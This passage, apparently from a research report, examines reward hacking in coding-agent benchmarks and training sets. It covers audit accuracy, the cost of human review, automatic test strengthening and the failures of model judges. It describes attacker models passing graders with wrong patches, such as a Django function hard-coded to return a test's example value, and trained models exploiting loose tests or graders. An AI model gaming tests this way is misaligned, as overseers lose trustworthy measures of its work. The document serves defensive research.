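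The automated audit was useful but far from reliable. Its precision of 57 percent and recall of 71 percent imply that it flagged 35 tasks, of which maintainers repaired 20, and missed 8 others that they repaired. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the audit had helped determine which tasks needed repair. In a separate trial on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, reviewers confirmed 12 of its 14 flags but also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

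As with SWE-Bench Pro, the repairs mainly let correct work pass. Version 2.1 fixes none of the four cases Rajan found in which an ordinary submission to version 2 passed with incorrect work. In one, the agent had to write a program that draws random numbers from a given distribution. Its program was wrong for skewed distributions, but the tests covered only the ordinary bell curve.

Later versions seem harder to hack. Rajan's attacker hacked only 2 of 62 tasks in version 4.1, and only after reading the tests. By then the maintainers had fixed more tasks, but they had also changed which tasks the benchmark contains, so the repairs may not be the only reason.

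### What human review would cost

The 404 hours that engineers spent on SWE-Bench Pro come to about 33 minutes for each of its 731 tasks. A training set is much larger. Liu and colleagues began their audit for Arctic-SWE with 17,861 tasks that had passed the fail-to-pass check. At the same rate, people would need

$$17{,}861 \times \frac{404}{731} \approx 9{,}900 \text{ hours}$$

to review them, or more than five years of full-time work for one person.

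This is probably too low, because the 33 minutes is an average over the whole benchmark, including tasks the engineers never had to examine. They spent their 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours on each. Liu and colleagues' audit found some fault in 11,538 of their tasks, and checking those at two hours each would take about 23,000 hours. Even at 33 minutes each, reviewing the 807,693 tasks in SWE-Universe would take roughly 446,000 hours, or about 250 working years.

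A large company could pay for 9,900 hours of human review, though an academic group usually could not. Neither could review a set as large as SWE-Universe this way in time for the next model. The tests might also still be flawed afterward, since SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept many wrong patches even after all that work. So people mostly use models to repair training sets.

### Automatic repair, step by step

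The usual method turns each known mistake into a new test. Take the attacker's patch that made a Django function return "memoryview", the existing test's example value, whatever the database held. A repair would go as follows:

1. Find a wrong patch that passes the tests. Here the attacker has supplied one.
2. Have a model write a test that the wrong patch should fail. It might store the text "abc" and require the function to return "abc".
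3. Run the new test on the gold patch. If the gold patch fails, the test is faulty, and the software discards it and tries again.
4. Run the new test on the wrong patch. If the wrong patch passes, the test blocks nothing.

A test that gives the expected result in both runs goes into the grader. The last two steps need only a container and a few seconds or minutes of computing, and require no judgement. They resemble the original fail-to-pass check, with a plausible wrong patch in place of the unrepaired code.

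Rajan measured what happens if builders skip the last step and instead ask a model whether the test would catch the wrong patch. Builders may be tempted to do this because running code requires a working environment for every task.

### When the repair is wrong

In Rajan's first repair experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 8 of which were truly hackable. Of the 105 generated tests that either passed or failed on the gold patch, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. A grader that included those 65 tests would have rejected the reference solution.

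The reasons were often mundane, such as a wrong import path or an argument given twice. One test required `escape()`, a function that encodes special characters in web pages, to decode them instead. Somebody running a single evaluation might notice such a test because every agent fails the task, but among the thousands of tasks in a training set it would look like another hard problem.

Rajan also had a model judge whether each new test blocked the wrong patch it was meant for. The judge approved 92 tests across four runs. Rajan then ran those tests and could settle 61 of the approvals. The judge was wrong about 30 of them:

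| Result of running an approved test | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Gold patch passes and wrong patch fails, as intended | 31 |
| Gold patch fails | 14 |
| Both patches pass, so the test blocks nothing | 16 |
| Could not be settled | 31 |

Running each test on the gold patch first removes the 14 errors in the second row. The judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 remaining cases, or 38 percent. Without that first check, the judge reported 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

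The experiment was small, and faults in Rajan's own software caused part of the poor result. In three of the four runs, the program read the wrong patches from a file that a later job had overwritten, so most of the new tests targeted patches other than the confirmed hacks. Another script applied only the parts of a patch that fit and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message. Rajan found them only by checking results that the judge had already approved, which supports checking by execution in any similar pipeline.

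A later version of the procedure worked much better. It produced a verified test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data (90 percent). For the other 34, no generated test both accepted the gold patch and rejected the wrong fix. It also produced verified tests for all nine wrong fixes in the sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. That audit covered 400 attempts and cost $2.51 in total. Liu and colleagues had a similar success rate, 92 percent, when they strengthened loose tests for Arctic-SWE.

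The 90 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier one in eight. In the first experiment, a task counted as repaired only if new tests blocked every known exploit, while the later figure counts each wrong fix separately.

### What a verified test leaves open

Verification shows that a test accepts the gold patch and rejects one wrong patch, but a different wrong patch may still pass. In the Django example, an attacker who could see the new test might write a patch that returns "abc" whenever the input is "abc". Builders can repeat the procedure with new attackers until none of them finds an exploit. Rajan reports that Zeng and colleagues' version of this loop, which also grades in a separate sandbox, cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at hacking Terminal-Bench tasks from 69.9 to 12.1 percent. At that rate, about one task in eight, a model would still receive many undeserved rewards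 in a long training run.

The new test may also reject correct patches that differ from the gold patch. This gap is more worrying because running the test on one correct solution can't reveal it. Rajan cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which found that only 9.21 percent of test suites written by language models both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues' rule against checks based on how the gold patch was written reduces this risk. To test for the problem directly, an agent could also write several solutions from the issue alone, as the second engineers did for SWE-Bench Pro. The new test would need revision if it rejected a correct one.

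Attacks also miss some faults that simpler methods find. Terminal-Bench-Science grades numerical results instead of code, and Rajan tested 40 of its graders by corrupting the reference results in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for five tasks accepted results that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so a submission could leave blank the locations it was supposed to find and still get full marks. None of the model attacks had exploited any of the five. Corrupting reference results needs no language model, but it works only where a program can tell in advance that a changed result is wrong, which is rarely possible for a software patch.

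### Drop, rewrite, strengthen or judge

A builder who finds a faulty training task has four main options, and they address different errors.

| Option | Main cost | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | Fewer tasks to train on | Faults that the audit missed |
| Rewrite the issue | One rewrite per task, and a check that the new text is sufficient | Loose tests, and hints about the solution |
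| Strengthen the tests | Attacks, new tests and several test runs per task | Wrong patches that nobody tried, and new tests that reject correct ones |
| Add a model judge | A judgement for every rollout | The judge's own mistakes, which training can exploit |

Dropping tasks is the simplest option and adds no new errors to the tasks that remain, but it can discard a lot of data. Liu and colleagues rejected 10,361 of their 17,861 tasks, or 58 percent, and more than half of the rejected ones had only loose tests. For imitation data, dropping is clearly the best choice. Someone training another model on SWE-smith's attempts can delete the 324 wrong fixes and lose 6.5 percent of the data, without writing any tests.

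Rewriting the issue, as Liu and colleagues did for some tasks, is the right repair when the tests are reasonable but the instructions are incomplete. Dan and colleagues' results suggest it works well. They looked closely at 27 repaired instructions, 18 of which belonged to tasks that every agent setup had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests check an arbitrary detail of how the developer wrote the fix, because instructions that mention the detail would give the solution away.

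Neither option makes a loose test stricter. Only new tests do that, and they keep the task available for training. Liu and colleagues' matched runs suggest that strengthened tests improve the trained model. However, their experiments did not compare strengthening loose tests with dropping the tasks, and their largest runs used only the 7,500 tasks that had passed the original audit. It is therefore unclear whether the recovered tasks would have improved those runs, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for new tests.

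A model judge could reject wrong patches during training without any change to the tests. But it would have to judge every rollout, which means about 143,000 judgements for one pass through 17,861 tasks with eight rollouts each. A new test takes very little compute to run once written. A mistaken test repair also affects only one task, while a weakness in the judge may affect all of them, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it, as happened with Sun and colleagues' learned grader. Rajan cites a study in which a model judge recognised deliberately harmful patches with only 55.4 percent accuracy. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to recognise, but the result is a reason not to rely on a judge alone.

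These methods work best together. A judge can flag suspicious patches that pass, an agent can turn each one into a test, and running the test can settle whether the repair is valid. Rajan's later audits followed roughly this order, but the review models could only dismiss patches that had already behaved differently from the gold patch when run, so a judge's flag alone never counted as evidence of a fault.

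### Getting repairs into training

Repairing a benchmark does little for a training set that contains different tasks. SWE-Bench Pro V2 corrected its instructions and grading files, but a builder who used the same recipe on other repositories would have to find and correct the equivalent faults again. Improvements to shared software, such as grading in a clean container, can spread to other datasets, but their builders still have to adopt them.

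The Terminal-Bench repairs drew on work by a company that trains on this kind of task. The release note from Terminal-Bench (2026) credits Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, with contributing to the fixes for 11 of the 28 tasks. Z.ai had already published its own corrected copy of the benchmark.

Rajan also sent repairs to the DeepSWE benchmark, with a pull request and a verified test for each of the nine tasks that the attacker had hacked. Rajan mentions no other upstream pull requests. The tests for SWE-smith would protect a future reinforcement learning run if its developers added them to their copy of the data, but they would not change SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was already trained on the wrong fixes.

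Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has numbered its releases as software developers do, and a change in the first number means people need to rerun their evaluations. Version numbers would help with training sets too, because a paper that names only "SWE-smith" or "R2E-Gym" doesn't identify which tests supplied the reward.

Re-examining old results takes fairly little work if somebody has kept the patches. Rajan wrote new tests for eight DeepSWE benchmark tasks that had accepted wrong patches from leading models, then ran them on all 437 passing patches that leaderboard models had submitted for those tasks. The new tests rejected 31. Twelve of these were the patches Rajan had already confirmed were wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, and some of them may be correct.

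Re-examining a trained model is harder, because it requires finding out what the model learned from the faulty rewards. Rajan made one small check of this kind on the other DeepSWE, the coding agent trained on R2E-Gym in 2025. The agent solved 43 percent of 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the first version of the audit had flagged as hackable, compared with 29 percent of the rest. With so few tasks, the gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.53), and three of the 14 later turned out to have accepted only the correct fix. A more informative check would run both the agent and its base model on many new tasks, then grade their patches with both the original and strengthened tests. If training on loose tests had taught the agent to write fixes that only look complete, the gap between the two grades should be wider for the agent than for the base model.
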